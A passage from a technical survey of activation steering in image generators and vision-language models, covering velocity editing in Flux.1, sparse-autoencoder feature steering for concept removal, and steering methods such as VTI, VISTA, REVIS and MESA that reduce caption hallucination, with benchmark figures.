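On Flux.1, changing the velocity lowered the share of pictures in which NudeNet found nudity from 70.7% to 37.3% on 79 unsafe prompts, and from 55.7% to 24.4% on 151 prompts designed to get past safeguards. The best competing method, ESD, reached 41.9% and 31.0%. The competing methods edit the weights or the prompt's embeddings, so the comparison does not show whether changing the velocity beats activation steering. Li and colleagues report much lower scores on prompts from the same two collections, but their scores for the unedited model are also lower, so the results are not comparable.

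Changing the velocity is the better choice for an unfamiliar architecture because it works on any flow model and doesn't require finding a layer, stream or block. It also suits editing existing pictures. Facchiano and colleagues apply the same formula to an encoded photograph, without first recovering the photograph's noise as h-space editing must. On 700 test images, their results matched the requested descriptions better than those of dedicated editing methods, though the measures give more weight to that match than to keeping the original pixels.

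The formula requires up to three runs of the network per step, whereas Flux.1 dev normally needs one and a steering vector adds almost no computation. The formula also has no gate, so it pushes the image toward "clothed" even when the prompt asks for a landscape. For a service that must suppress a fixed list of concepts in every image, gated activation steering takes less computation and leaves most unrelated requests unaffected.

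## Steering images with sparse-autoencoder features

Most of the steering vectors so far began with a concept that the experimenter had chosen. With a sparse autoencoder, the experimenter first trains it, without labels, on a large collection of a generator's activations to obtain a dictionary of thousands of directions, called features. Someone then looks at the pictures that activate each feature to work out what it represents. Any feature with a recognisable meaning can serve as a steering vector.

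### Training the dictionary

The network has two parts. An encoder turns an activation h into a list of coefficients s, one per feature, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

s = TopK(W(h − b) + a)

h′ = b + s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + … + sₙfₙ

Training sets the matrix W, the constants a and b, and the features f₁ to fₙ, which all have length 1. TopK keeps the k largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero, so each activation becomes a sum of at most k features. The training loss is

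‖h − h′‖² + α · L_aux

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second counteracts dead features, which have not been active on any recent training example (typically the last 10 million). It measures how well the dead features alone can rebuild the activation, so training tends to bring them back into use. The dictionary usually has several times more features than the activation has numbers, so the feature directions cannot all be perpendicular. The method therefore works best when few concepts occur together.

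Suppose that a patch has the activation h = (2.1, 3.2), and that the encoder gives the coefficient 2 to a "hat" feature (1, 0) and 3 to a "red" feature (0, 1). With b = 0, the decoder returns (2, 3), leaving an error of (0.1, 0.2). The experimenter can now steer in three ways:

- Switch the feature on by adding a chosen amount of it to selected patches. Adding 5 times "hat" gives (7.1, 3.2).
- Subtract the feature where it is active, in proportion to its coefficient. This gives (2.1, 3.2) − 2 × (1, 0) = (0.1, 3.2). A patch with a coefficient of 0 does not change.
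- Multiply the coefficient by a number m and rebuild the activation with the decoder. With m = 0 the decoder returns (0, 3), and adding the error back gives (0.1, 3.2), the same as subtraction.

When the reconstruction error is added back, multiplying a coefficient s by m is the same as adding (m − 1)s times the feature. A large negative multiplier therefore changes the activation a lot. With m = −20, the example becomes (−39.9, 3.2), about ten times as long as the original.

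### The features of SDXL Turbo

Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of SDXL Turbo as it generated images in a single step. They describe this as the first use of the method to interpret a text-to-image diffusion model. The U-Net has 11 transformer blocks that receive the prompt. By switching off one block at a time, they found the four that most influenced the image, and they trained an autoencoder for each. The training data were the updates that each block adds to its input, collected from 1.5 million prompts. Each image gives 16 × 16 patches, so each autoencoder was trained on 384 million vectors of 1,280 numbers. Each had 5,120 features.

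The blocks specialise. Features from down.2.1 mostly affect composition, such as which objects and people appear in the scene. Features from up.0.0 add local details, such as the buttons on a suit, and work only in suitable surroundings. Features from up.0.1 control colour, texture and lighting. The fourth block, mid.0, has more abstract features, and changing them had little visible effect.

Pictures that strongly activated the same feature resembled one another, with an average CLIP similarity of 0.70 to 0.76 depending on the block. The average was 0.65 to 0.67 for pictures that strongly activated the same neuron and 0.57 for random pictures.

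To test steering with the features, Surkov and colleagues generated two pictures from the same noise, using prompts that differed in one respect, such as naming a pig or a bunny. They then moved the features most specific to the first picture into the generation of the second. For eight of nine kinds of edit, features brought the picture closer to the new prompt than neurons did for the same amount of change. The exception was deleting an object, which often moved elsewhere instead. Features also beat a simple form of activation steering that transfers the blocks' whole updates, though Surkov and colleagues call that baseline "highly effective". As they transferred more features, the result approached the baseline's.

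The dictionaries trained on one-step generation also worked without further training on SDXL Turbo's four-step process and on the original SDXL, which needs 20 steps or more. In SDXL, guidance caused the cancellation described earlier for steering vectors. Adding a "tiger texture" feature in both passes had no visible effect, even at twice the usual strength. Adding it in the prompted pass and subtracting it in the other worked best.

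### Dictionaries for Flux.1

Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, trained dictionaries on Flux.1 schnell, which has 12 billion parameters. Ordinary training left more than 99% of the features dead. The image activations vary mostly along a few dozen directions, and the few surviving features lay in that small subspace. They then rotated the activations onto their principal components and scaled each component to equal spread before training, which cut the share of dead features to under 30%.

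Steering was less successful than in SDXL Turbo. Adding an anime feature at the last double-stream block changed the picture for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person". Steering at every step caused visible artefacts, so only the first five of seven steps were steered. Subtracting features removed only small details. The block's position may explain some of this, since the steering experiments on diffusion transformers found that vectors work best when added early. Surkov and colleagues also trained a dictionary at this block and got good example pictures by adding the feature to the output of every later layer as well.

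### How SAeUron picks and suppresses features

To suppress a concept, the experimenter has to find the features that belong to it. In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) trained two dictionaries on a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that can draw 20 kinds of object in 50 styles. One covers a block that mainly affects objects, and the other a block that mainly affects style. They trained both on activations from all 50 denoising steps. Each dictionary has 20,480 features and keeps 32 active per patch.

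For a concept c and a denoising step t, SAeUron scores each feature i by comparing pictures with the concept (D₁) and without it (D₀):

score(i) = μᵢ(D₁) / Σⱼ μⱼ(D₁) − μᵢ(D₀) / Σⱼ μⱼ(D₀)

Here μᵢ(D) is the feature's average coefficient at step t over the set D. If a "cat's ear" feature makes up 6% of all activity on cat pictures and 0.5% on other pictures, its score is 0.055. Dividing by the total prevents features that are active on everything from dominating the ranking. Nearly all features score close to zero, and SAeUron selects the few with the highest scores.

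During generation, the selected features change at every step and every patch by the rule

sᵢ → γ · μᵢ(D₁) · sᵢ, if sᵢ > μᵢ(D)

where D is the whole set of pictures and γ is a negative multiplier. The condition leaves patches alone where the feature is only weakly active. For styles, one feature and γ = −1 were enough in every case. Objects needed separate settings, from one feature with γ = −15 for cats to 30 features with γ = −25 for trees.

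These large multipliers seem to be necessary. When Cywiński and Deja tested removing cats, dogs and towers, setting the selected features to zero removed the object from at most 8.7% of pictures, however many features they selected. Using 20 features and multipliers from −10 to −20 removed it from 94% to 96%. Large multipliers are probably needed because SAeUron edits only one block, while the other blocks still carry the concept. Gaintseva and colleagues similarly found that steering a single cross-attention layer had almost no effect.

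A classifier no longer recognised the suppressed style in 95.8% of pictures, and it still recognised 99.1% of the other styles. For objects, the figures averaged 78.8% and 95.5%, but some failures were large. Suppressing cats also removed every dog and left only 3.0% of rabbits recognisable. When humans were suppressed, the classifier still found them in 91.4% of pictures. For cats and dogs, Cywiński and Deja traced the damage to one feature, active on the heads of both animals, that the score selected for both concepts in the first ten denoising steps. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) adds a training loss to address such overlaps by pushing the activity patterns of different concepts apart.

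### Locating a concept without steering along its feature

In *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) accept that features are good at locating a concept but question using them to remove it. They tested SAeUron's dictionary, the one from SDXL Turbo, and two trained with concept labels. Of these two, *SAEmnesia* (2025), by some of the same researchers, ties each concept to a single feature, and G-SAE adapts a similar idea from language models.

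They first compared activations before and after suppression, using the median multiplier for each method. For SAeUron, 27.6% of the individual values fell outside the original distribution, and 51.3% of the activation vectors had lengths that the unedited model did not produce. On SDXL Turbo, the figures were 83.7% and 100%. The later layers therefore receive inputs unlike any they received in training, and the images show grey blotches, flat areas of one colour and ghostly silhouettes.

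Their alternative, patch embedding replacement, uses the dictionary only to detect the concept. At each step, it marks every patch where any of the concept's features exceeds its average coefficient, along with the neighbouring patches. It then overwrites each marked patch's activation with that of a randomly chosen unmarked patch from the same picture. The inserted activations stay close to the normal distribution because the model has just computed them. The method also needs no multiplier, whereas SAeUron has to try seven values for each object.

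With SAeUron's dictionary, replacing the detected patches and their neighbours removed the object from 85.4% of pictures, compared with 49.1% when only the detected patches were replaced. Copying from the nearest unmarked patch worked less well than copying from a random one (59.5% against 77.8% with SAEmnesia's dictionary), probably because nearby patches still contain traces of the object.

The table compares steering and replacement with the same dictionaries. A vision-language model judged whether each picture contained artefacts.

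| Dictionary and edit | Object no longer recognised | Other objects recognised | Styles recognised | Pictures with artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron, steering | 87.2% | 85.6% | 74.1% | 57.0% |
| SAeUron, replacement | 85.4% | 81.1% | 86.6% | 16.3% |
| SAEmnesia, steering | 94.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% | 49.8% |
| SAEmnesia, replacement | 91.4% | 91.9% | 98.0% | 15.5% |
| G-SAE, steering | 78.1% | 96.1% | 95.6% | 43.1% |
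| G-SAE, replacement | 94.0% | 96.1% | 95.9% | 22.5% |
| SDXL Turbo, steering | 13.9% | 85.6% | – | 61.0% |
| SDXL Turbo, replacement | 14.4% | 86.1% | – | 8.0% |

Replacement reduced artefacts with every dictionary. It also made pictures of objects that should stay look more normal. For SAeUron, their FID fell from 50.6 to 34.9. The first column may overstate steering's success, because a ruined picture counts as a successful removal if the classifier no longer recognises the object.

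People saw a larger difference than the automatic judge did. Eighteen annotators examined 150 pictures and found artefacts in 90.7% of those made by steering with SAEmnesia and 10.0% of those made by replacement. The automatic judge's rates were 39.5% and 14.0%. In a second study, people preferred replacement in 885 of the 927 judgements that expressed a preference. They rated both pictures as bad in another 231 judgements, so replacement often fails too. The artefact rate for dogs fell only from 56.9% to 52.9%, and for humans it stayed at 31.4%. On the nudity prompts, replacement lowered the number of detections from 47 to 27 for SAEmnesia, but the number rose from 18 to 21 for SAeUron.

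Two comparisons weaken the case for replacement as a method of removal. Cassano and colleagues report that SAeUron's steering averages 82.3% over the first three columns and replacement averages 84.4%, but Cywiński and Deja's own figures for steering average 90.0%. Cywiński and Deja add the reconstruction error back, while the formula that Cassano and colleagues give for the same method leaves it out. If Cassano and colleagues' code also leaves it out, that could account for some of the gap between the two steering averages and some of the artefacts.

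On SDXL Turbo, replacement made the pictures cleaner but left the object recognisable in more than 85% of them. Cassano and colleagues intervened at up.0.1, the block that Surkov and colleagues associate with colour and texture. A block that handles objects might have worked better.

Replacement does not protect against deliberate attacks either. After an attacker optimised a short prefix for each prompt, SAeUron's success at removing objects fell from 83.7% to 34.2% with steering and from 84.6% to 28.3% with replacement. Cywiński and Deja found a similar drop with steering but argue that it exaggerates the problem. In their examples the object was still absent, but the classifier has to assign a label to every image and sometimes assigned the removed object's label.

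The argument against steering is strongest for objects at a single block, where removal needed large multipliers. SAeUron suppresses a style with a much weaker intervention, using one feature and γ = −1, and Surkov and colleagues made clean edits by adding features at moderate strength. The experiments therefore don't show that sparse features are generally unsuitable for steering.

### When a dictionary is worth its training cost

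SAeUron's object dictionary took 27 hours and 40 minutes to train on one RTX A5000 graphics card, and its style dictionary took 59 hours. Training the object dictionary took roughly as long as computing 240 CASteer vectors from 50 prompt pairs each, though the cards and models differ. Even with a trained dictionary, each new concept needs example pictures (from 80 prompts for an object) and, for steering, a search for the multiplier. A dictionary is therefore hard to justify for suppressing one concept that prompts can describe.

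Sparse-autoencoder features also work poorly for abstract concepts. On the prompts for inappropriate content, SAeUron lowered the share of images that the Q16 classifier flagged only from 46.9% to 44.6%, while CASteer's averaged vector nearly halved it. Cywiński and Deja suggest that their features represent visible things such as ears and whiskers, so no small set of them corresponds to hate or harassment.

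The case for a dictionary is stronger when many visual concepts must be suppressed at once. With a single dictionary, SAeUron suppressed 49 of the 50 styles together. It removed the unwanted styles from 99.3% of pictures, and the remaining style was still recognisable in 96.7%. The steering-vector experiments combined only a few concepts at a time. However, the dictionary's training data must cover the concepts. When Cywiński and Deja trained one on half of the styles, it removed 99.8% of those but only 51.0% of the others.

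Locating a concept is a weaker reason to train a sparse autoencoder, because CASteer's dot product already does this without training. The dot product could in principle also mark the patches to replace. Cassano and colleagues tested patch replacement only with sparse autoencoders, so it is unclear whether a mean-difference vector would detect objects as well as a sparse autoencoder does.

A dictionary is most useful when nobody knows in advance which directions to look for, because prompt pairs can only produce a vector for a concept someone has already thought of. GPT-4o could caption the composition features of SDXL Turbo from example pictures, with labels such as eyewear, indoor plants and spectator seating, so a user can browse the features and try one out.

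## Steering a vision-language model toward what the image shows

Vision-language models often describe things that are not in the image, an error called hallucination. *REVIS* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Qwen2.5-VL, captioning a photograph of a ribbon-cutting ceremony, described an adult as wearing a helmet that was actually on a child. Several methods try to prevent such errors by steering the model toward the image as it writes. They differ mainly in the contrast they use to build the steering vector.

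### Why the models describe absent objects

The language model inside a vision-language model has learned from text which things usually occur together. These expectations, known as the language prior, affect every word it writes. If a photograph shows a dining table, the word "chairs" becomes likely even if there are no chairs. *The Hidden Life of Tokens* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which models produced similar hallucinations even without the image.

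Li and colleagues also measured how the balance between the image and the language prior shifts during an answer. They had LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, describe 500 photographs from COCO. GPT-4o listed the words each description got right, the words it invented, and words for visible things it left out. At each step of the answer, they applied the model's final matrix to the activations of the last five layers and recorded each word's rank. As the answer grew, the correct words fell in rank and the invented words rose. Part of the fall may occur because a description has less reason to name an object it has already named. The omitted words ranked around 5,000th of 32,000, which suggests that the model had registered some of what it did not mention.

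Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models via Latent Space Steering*, trace some hallucinations to the vision encoder. When they added noise to images, about 15% of the encoder's features changed a lot, although the images' content stayed the same. Averaging the features over many noisy copies of an image reduced hallucination, while adding noise without averaging tended to increase it.

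### CHAIR and POPE

Two benchmarks supply most of the evidence. In CHAIR, the model describes a COCO photograph in detail, and the objects it mentions are compared with the dataset's list of objects in the photograph. CHAIR_S is the share of captions that mention at least one absent object, and CHAIR_I is the share of all mentioned objects that are absent. Suppose a photograph contains a dog, a ball, a tree and a person, and the caption mentions a dog, a ball and a bench. One of the three mentioned objects is absent, so CHAIR_I is 33%, and the caption counts toward CHAIR_S. Recall is 50%, because the caption mentions two of the four objects present.

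The caption "A dog" would score 0 on both CHAIR measures, with a recall of 25%. A reply that declined to describe the photograph would also score 0. A method can therefore do well on CHAIR by making the model write less. Recall and average caption length help to detect this.

Longer captions also contain more errors without steering. When Wu and colleagues limited the captions of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL to 64, 128 and 512 tokens, CHAIR_S was 9%, 22% and 52%. A longer caption has more chances to contain an error, but CHAIR_I also rose, from 5.3% to 11.1%, so the objects mentioned later were more often wrong. This fits the idea that the image's influence fades as the caption gets longer. In the 7-billion-parameter version, CHAIR_I rose less, from 6.4% to 8.1%.

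POPE asks yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" It chooses the objects at random, from the most common ones in the dataset (the popular setting), or from those that often appear alongside objects in the image (the adversarial setting). Precision is the share of "yes" answers that are correct, recall is the share of objects in the image that the model confirms, and F1 combines the two. Since each answer is a single word, POPE hardly tests how a model behaves as its answer gets longer.

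### VTI: averaged images and altered captions

Liu and colleagues call their method visual and textual intervention, or VTI, and it uses two sets of steering vectors. For the image vectors, they mask random patches in 50 copies of an image, average the vision encoder's activations over the copies, and subtract the activation h for the intact image:

Δ_image = h̄ − h

Here h̄ is the average over the masked copies. They compute this difference for 50 images and keep the first principal component to remove details specific to single images. Adding this component should give a new image's features some of the stability of averaging without running 50 copies. They describe the masking as mild, but the reported mask ratio of 0.99 suggests each copy shows only about 1% of the picture.

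The text vectors come from pairs of captions for the same images. One caption is correct, and a GPT model produces a version with hallucinated content, such as objects that often occur with the real ones. The difference is

Δ_text = h(image, correct caption) − h(image, hallucinated caption)

where h is the language model's activation at the last token. The first principal component again gives the direction. In an example pair that Liu and colleagues print, the correct caption has six sentences and the hallucinated one three, so the captions differ in length as well as truth. A vector built from such pairs could also carry a preference about how much to write.

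While the model runs, VTI adds the image vectors to every token at every layer of the vision encoder with strength α, and the text vectors at every layer of the language model with strength β. On POPE, Liu and colleagues set both strengths to 0.9. On CHAIR, they used α = 0.2 and β = 0.4 to keep the captions close to their original length.

On 500 photographs, the image and text vectors together lowered CHAIR_S for LLaVA-1.5 from 51.0% to 35.8%. Used alone, the image vectors lowered it to 43.2% and the text vectors to 41.0%. For InstructBLIP, another vision-language model, both together lowered it from 54.0% to 43.4%. Average accuracy on POPE rose from 79.8% to 86.5% for LLaVA-1.5, from 76.3% to 81.8% for InstructBLIP and from 83.5% to 85.2% for Qwen-VL. On 96 questions covering objects, attributes, counting and spatial relations, GPT-4 found hallucinations in 62% of LLaVA-1.5's answers without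 VTI and 51% with it.

### VISTA: a new vector for each image

VTI uses the same vectors for every image, so they cannot carry what a particular image shows. VISTA, the method of Li and colleagues, computes a fresh vector each time. The model reads the prompt once with the image and once without it, and the vector at each layer is the difference between the two activations at the last token:

v = h(image, question) − h(question)

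At every layer and every step of the answer, VISTA adds this vector with strength λ and then restores the activation's original length:

h' = (h + λv) · ‖h‖ / ‖h + λv‖

With h = (3, 4), v = (10, 0) and λ = 0.2, adding λv to h gives (5, 4), which has length 6.4. Rescaling to the original length of 5 gives (3.9, 3.1). The second component shrinks even though v is zero there, so stronger steering shrinks the rest of the activation more.

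VISTA also changes how the model chooses words. In Li and colleagues' ranking analysis, words with content, such as the names of objects, ranked highest just before the final layer, while the final layer favoured words like "this" and "a". VISTA therefore combines the final scores with the average scores o_early from the five layers before:

o' = 0.7 · o_final + 0.3 · o_early

The number of layers mixed in affects CHAIR_S. At a weight of 0.3, CHAIR_S was 62.0% with only the second-to-last layer and 42.8% with five layers.

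The table shows the results on 500 photographs when the model always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

| Model | Strength λ | CHAIR_S, before → after | CHAIR_I, before → after | POPE accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.17 | 46.4% → 20.4% | 12.1% → 6.9% | 84.8% → 86.2% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.10 | 35.2% → 19.8% | 10.7% → 6.0% | 76.8% → 77.1% |
| Shikra | 0.12 | 56.8% → 31.4% | 14.8% → 9.7% | 81.3% → 82.4% |
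| InstructBLIP | 0.17 | 38.0% → 27.4% | 10.7% → 8.1% | 84.4% → 84.9% |

The gains on POPE are small. Li and colleagues lowered λ to 0.01 for that test because the image's influence has no time to fade in a one-word answer. PAI, a method that increases attention to the image tokens, came close to VISTA on LLaVA-1.5, with a CHAIR_S of 22.8%, but did worse on the other models Li and colleagues could run it on. VISTA generated 27.5 tokens per second, compared with 35.0 for the unsteered model.

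Setting λ too high lowers the captions' F1 score, which Li and colleagues use to measure overall quality. The example captions also suggest that the steered model writes less. VISTA shortens the caption in all four LLaVA-1.5 examples. In one MiniGPT-4 example, a caption about a tennis player shrinks from five sentences to three. The new caption corrects the description of how she holds the racket but omits her hat, her ponytail and the net.

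### REVIS: removing the overlap with language expectations

Wu and colleagues start from a similar contrast, averaged over 100 examples. Their raw visual vector is the activation for an image with its correct caption, minus the activation for the same caption without the image:

v_raw = average of h(image, correct caption) − h(no image, correct caption)

On Qwen2.5-VL, adding this vector reduced hallucination more than VTI at strengths below 0.4. Above 0.5 the results quickly got worse. At about 0.7 the CHAIR score fell to zero, but only because the model repeated itself endlessly or wrote nothing.

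They attribute the collapse to the language prior, which they estimate with a second contrast that involves no image at all:

v_prior = average of h(no image, hallucinated caption) − h(no image, refusal)

The refusals are replies such as "I don't see any image here", so the vector points from admitting ignorance toward guessing. In deep layers, v_raw and v_prior pointed in similar directions, which means that a push toward the image was also a push toward guessing. REVIS removes the shared part, as RASteer does for the concepts it protects:

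v_vis = v_raw − (v_raw·v_prior / ‖v_prior‖²) v_prior

If v_raw = (3, 1) and v_prior = (1, 1), the dot product is 4 and the squared length of v_prior is 2, so the formula subtracts 2 × (1, 1) and leaves (1, −1). Steering along this vector doesn't change how far the activation lies along v_prior, the guessing direction. Because the formula divides by the squared length, the length of v_prior doesn't affect the result. If the two vectors were nearly parallel, almost nothing would remain. For example, a v_raw of (3, 2.8) would become (0.1, −0.1). Wu and colleagues say that this did not happen in their experiments.

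They used the new vector at strengths up to 2.0 on Qwen2.5-VL without a collapse, and they take this as proof that the overlap caused the collapse. But removing the overlap also shortens the vector, from 3.2 to 1.4 in the example, so a strength of 1.6 with the new vector moves the activation about as far as 0.7 with the old one. A fair test would compare the two vectors scaled to the same length. The new vector also has a limit. On LLaVA-1.5, a strength of 1.1 added correct details to a caption, but 1.5 made the model output little more than "image.jpg".

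VTI and VISTA edit every layer of the language model, whereas REVIS edits one and does so only when the answer seems to be losing contact with the image. It scores each activation by

R(h) = −cos(h, v_vis)

where a higher score means a greater risk of hallucination. To choose the layer, Wu and colleagues ask existence questions about 100 COCO photographs and search backwards from the last layer for one where wrong answers have a higher average score than correct ones. The threshold is a percentile of the scores for correct answers (the 80th for Qwen2.5-VL). When the score of the current activation exceeds it, REVIS adds αv_vis, with α = 1.6 for Qwen2.5-VL and 1.1 for the two LLaVA models.

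The choice of steering layer makes a large difference. On Qwen2.5-VL, steering at layer 27 gave a CHAIR_S of 25%, while layer 26 gave 32%, slightly worse than no steering. Without the threshold, LLaVA-1.5 fell into endless repetition, but Qwen2.5-VL was almost unaffected.

| Model | CHAIR_S, before → after | CHAIR_I, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 54% → 30% | 15.8% → 14.2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 30% → 26% | 7.5% → 6.3% |
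| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 31% → 25% | 8.1% → 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32 billion parameters | 52% → 46% | 11.1% → 9.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 45% → 43% | 9.1% → 7.9% |
| InternVL3 | 29% → 24% | 8.4% → 7.9% |
| InternVL3.5 | 30% → 23% | 9.1% → 5.7% |

CHAIR_S fell for all seven models, which is good evidence that the method has an effect. The size of the effect is less certain, because the test used only 100 photographs, so each caption changes the score by one percentage point. On the smaller Qwen2.5-VL, strengths from 1.0 to 2.0 in steps of 0.2 gave CHAIR_S scores of 27%, 26%, 29%, 25%, 30% and 29%. The chosen strength, 1.6, had the lowest score, but the scores show no clear trend.

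Wu and colleagues also checked general ability with MM-Vet, a benchmark of open-ended questions that combine skills such as reading text and arithmetic. REVIS raised the score of Qwen2.5-VL from 70.2 to 72.2 but lowered that of LLaVA-1.5 from 35.9 to 33.5. In their run of VTI, the score of Qwen2.5-VL fell to 56.4. VTI lowered CHAIR_S from 14% to 9% when captions were limited to 64 tokens, but raised it from 31% to 35% when the limit was 512. Evidently, fixed vectors that work at every layer of one model can make another considerably worse.

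### MESA: learning how to disturb the image

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction*, criticize how VTI perturbs the image. Masking the image or adding noise changes the model's tendency to hallucinate, but also its word choice and where it stops, so the resulting vector mixes all three. Their method, MESA, trains a small network to produce a perturbation δ of the image tokens that should affect only hallucination.

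The training needs examples of what the model predicts when it can't see properly. Zhang and colleagues degrade each image with noise, masking, blur and shuffled pieces, also run the model without the image, and record the predictions for the first token of the answer. They then train the small network, with the vision-language model frozen, to minimise

L = Σₖ wₖ · KL(P_δ ‖ P_degraded,ₖ) + KL(P_δ ‖ P_original)

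KL measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another, P_δ is the prediction with the disturbance, and the weights wₖ favour the degradations that change the prediction most. The first term moves the predictions toward those for degraded images, and the second keeps them close to the original predictions. The two terms would conflict if they covered the same tokens, so the second leaves out the most likely tokens (for example the top five), where hallucinated words usually appear.

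The steering vector for each layer is the first principal component of the differences h − h_δ, where h is an activation without the disturbance and h_δ is the activation with it. MESA adds this vector at all layers to the tokens the model generates, with a strength of 1.4 on CHAIR. On 1,000 photographs, CHAIR_S fell from 48.8% to 31.0% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 38.7% to 29.0% for Qwen-VL.

On LLaVA-1.5, training with only the first loss term, which is supposed to capture hallucination, lowered CHAIR_S to 46.4%. Training with only the second, which keeps predictions close to the originals, lowered it to 41.6%. Using both terms works best, but the second contains no hallucination signal and still did better alone than the first, so the vectors probably capture something besides hallucination.

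### A vector from one example

It is still unclear how many examples are needed. VTI uses 50 images and REVIS uses 100 pairs. *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs* (Shi, Yang and Liu, 2026) fits a vector to a single example and adds it to the image tokens at one layer. In a preliminary test on 500 photographs, a vector from one randomly chosen image lowered CHAIR_S from 53.0% to 51.4%, with a spread of 3.1 points between runs. Fitting a separate vector to each image lowered it to 47.8%. Recall fell from 81.0% to 80.1% in both cases. The gain from one random image is smaller than the spread, so the choice of example matters. The full method picks an image on which the model's answers vary most in quality, and Shi and colleagues report that it consistently reduces hallucination.

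### Shorter and more cautious answers

The evidence that steering shortens captions is clearest for VTI. The model ends an answer by choosing a special end token. Zhang and colleagues fed LLaVA-1.5 fixed captions and measured, at each step, the gap in score between the highest-scoring other token and the end token. VTI narrowed this gap throughout, so the model was more likely to stop early.

The table combines their measurements with those of Liu and colleagues. Each cell gives the value without and with steering.

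| Method and source | Model | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | Recall | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VTI, Liu and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 | 51.0% → 35.8% | 15.2% → 11.1% | 75.2% → 76.8% | 102.2 → 93.8 |
| VTI, Liu and colleagues | InstructBLIP | 54.0% → 43.4% | 18.1% → 11.8% | 71.1% → 70.1% | 115.3 → 105.8 |
| VTI, Zhang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 | 48.8% → 40.7% | 13.4% → 12.0% | 77.7% → 75.1% | 98.7 → 80.3 |
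| VTI, Zhang and colleagues | Qwen-VL | 38.7% → 31.4% | 14.3% → 9.3% | 72.7% → 72.3% | 82.4 → 70.1 |
| MESA, Zhang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 | 48.8% → 31.0% | 13.4% → 8.6% | 77.7% → 75.8% | 98.7 → 93.5 |
| MESA, Zhang and colleagues | Qwen-VL | 38.7% → 29.0% | 14.3% → 8.2% | 72.7% → 72.7% | 82.4 → 83.7 |

When Zhang and colleagues tested VTI on LLaVA-1.5, captions became 19% shorter and CHAIR_S fell by 17%, while CHAIR_I, which depends less on length, fell by only a tenth. Shorter captions could explain most of that improvement, but not the result on Qwen-VL, where captions became 15% shorter, CHAIR_I fell by a third and recall hardly changed. The text removed there must have contained few correct objects. In Liu and colleagues' own test on LLaVA-1.5, recall rose slightly. Zhang and colleagues tested VTI as a competitor to their own method, so their figures may not reflect its best settings.

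MESA's reductions are harder to attribute to length, at least with greedy decoding. When LLaVA-1.5 instead sampled from the likely tokens, MESA shortened its captions by about a tenth, and recall fell by 1 to 4 points depending on the sampling method. At a strength of 1.6, recall fell sharply even with greedy decoding.

A model can also become more cautious without writing less, by answering "no" more often, which shows in its precision and recall on POPE. In Zhang and colleagues' test of LLaVA-1.5 in the popular setting, VTI raised precision from 79% to 93% but lowered recall from 90% to 78%, so the steered model invented fewer objects but denied more real ones. MESA had a smaller effect in the same direction, raising precision to 90% and lowering recall to 85%. Liu and colleagues, however, found that VTI raised both precision, from 82% to 92%, and recall, from 77% to 82%. The two groups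 report similar scores with VTI and disagree mainly about the unsteered model, perhaps because they used different decoding methods.

REVIS shifted Qwen2.5-VL in the opposite direction, making it more likely to say an object was present, whether or not it was. In the adversarial setting, where the absent objects are plausible ones, recall rose from 79.9% to 86.4% and accuracy from 87.1% to 87.8%. POPE has equal numbers of questions about present and absent objects, so these figures imply that the share of absent objects the model wrongly confirmed rose from about 6% to 11%.

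## Moving a steering vector between text and images

Most of the vectors meant to reduce hallucination came from running a model on images that someone had to choose, degrade or pair with captions. Contrast pairs are easier to make from sentences, so it would be useful if a vector built from text also worked on image tokens. This transfer also matters for safety, because refusal directions usually come from text prompts, while the harmful part of a request may be in an image.

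### Vectors from the language model inside a vision-language model

Developers often build a vision-language model by connecting a vision encoder to a trained language model and training the two together on images with text. Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested whether steering vectors from the original language model still work after that training. They took vectors from Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B and added them to the vision-language models built from those three, PaliGemma2-3B, PaliGemma2-10B and Idefics3-8B.

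Their mean-difference vector does not need contrast pairs. For each of four kinds of visual concept (spatial relations, counting, attributes and objects), they collected 20 sentences and marked one word in each, such as "on" in "The cat is on the table". The vector at a given layer is

v = average activation of the marked words − average activation of the other words in the same sentences

They multiply the steering vector v by a strength α and add it to the vision-language model's activations at the same layer, at the image tokens, the question's tokens or both. To choose the layer and α, they try 16 layers and six strengths on 500 to 600 practice questions. They also test vectors made from sparse-autoencoder features and from a linear classifier's weights.

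The spatial vector points from ordinary words toward spatial words in general, so it does not push the model toward "left" over "right". Gan and colleagues used it to improve the model's accuracy on questions about position.

In a simpler test, they showed PaliGemma2-10B a plain yellow-orange image and added a "red" direction to the image tokens at layer 20. A sparse autoencoder had found this direction in the text-only Gemma-2-9B. As the strength grew, the model's most likely colour word changed from yellow-orange to orange (peaking at a strength of 50) and then to red (above 75). With a "blue" direction and a green image, the word changed to teal and then blue. The intermediate colours suggest that the vector combined with the colour in the image, since a vector that only made the word "blue" more likely would not be expected to produce "teal".

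The main test used CV-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about photographs. The table shows the accuracy without steering and the percentage-point change produced by the mean-difference vector.

| Model | Task | Unsteered | Question tokens | Image tokens | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-3B | Spatial relations | 76.0% | +7.3 | +2.7 | +5.3 |
| PaliGemma2-10B | Spatial relations | 79.3% | +4.0 | −0.7 | +4.0 |
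| Idefics3-8B | Spatial relations | 73.3% | +6.7 | +3.3 | +7.3 |
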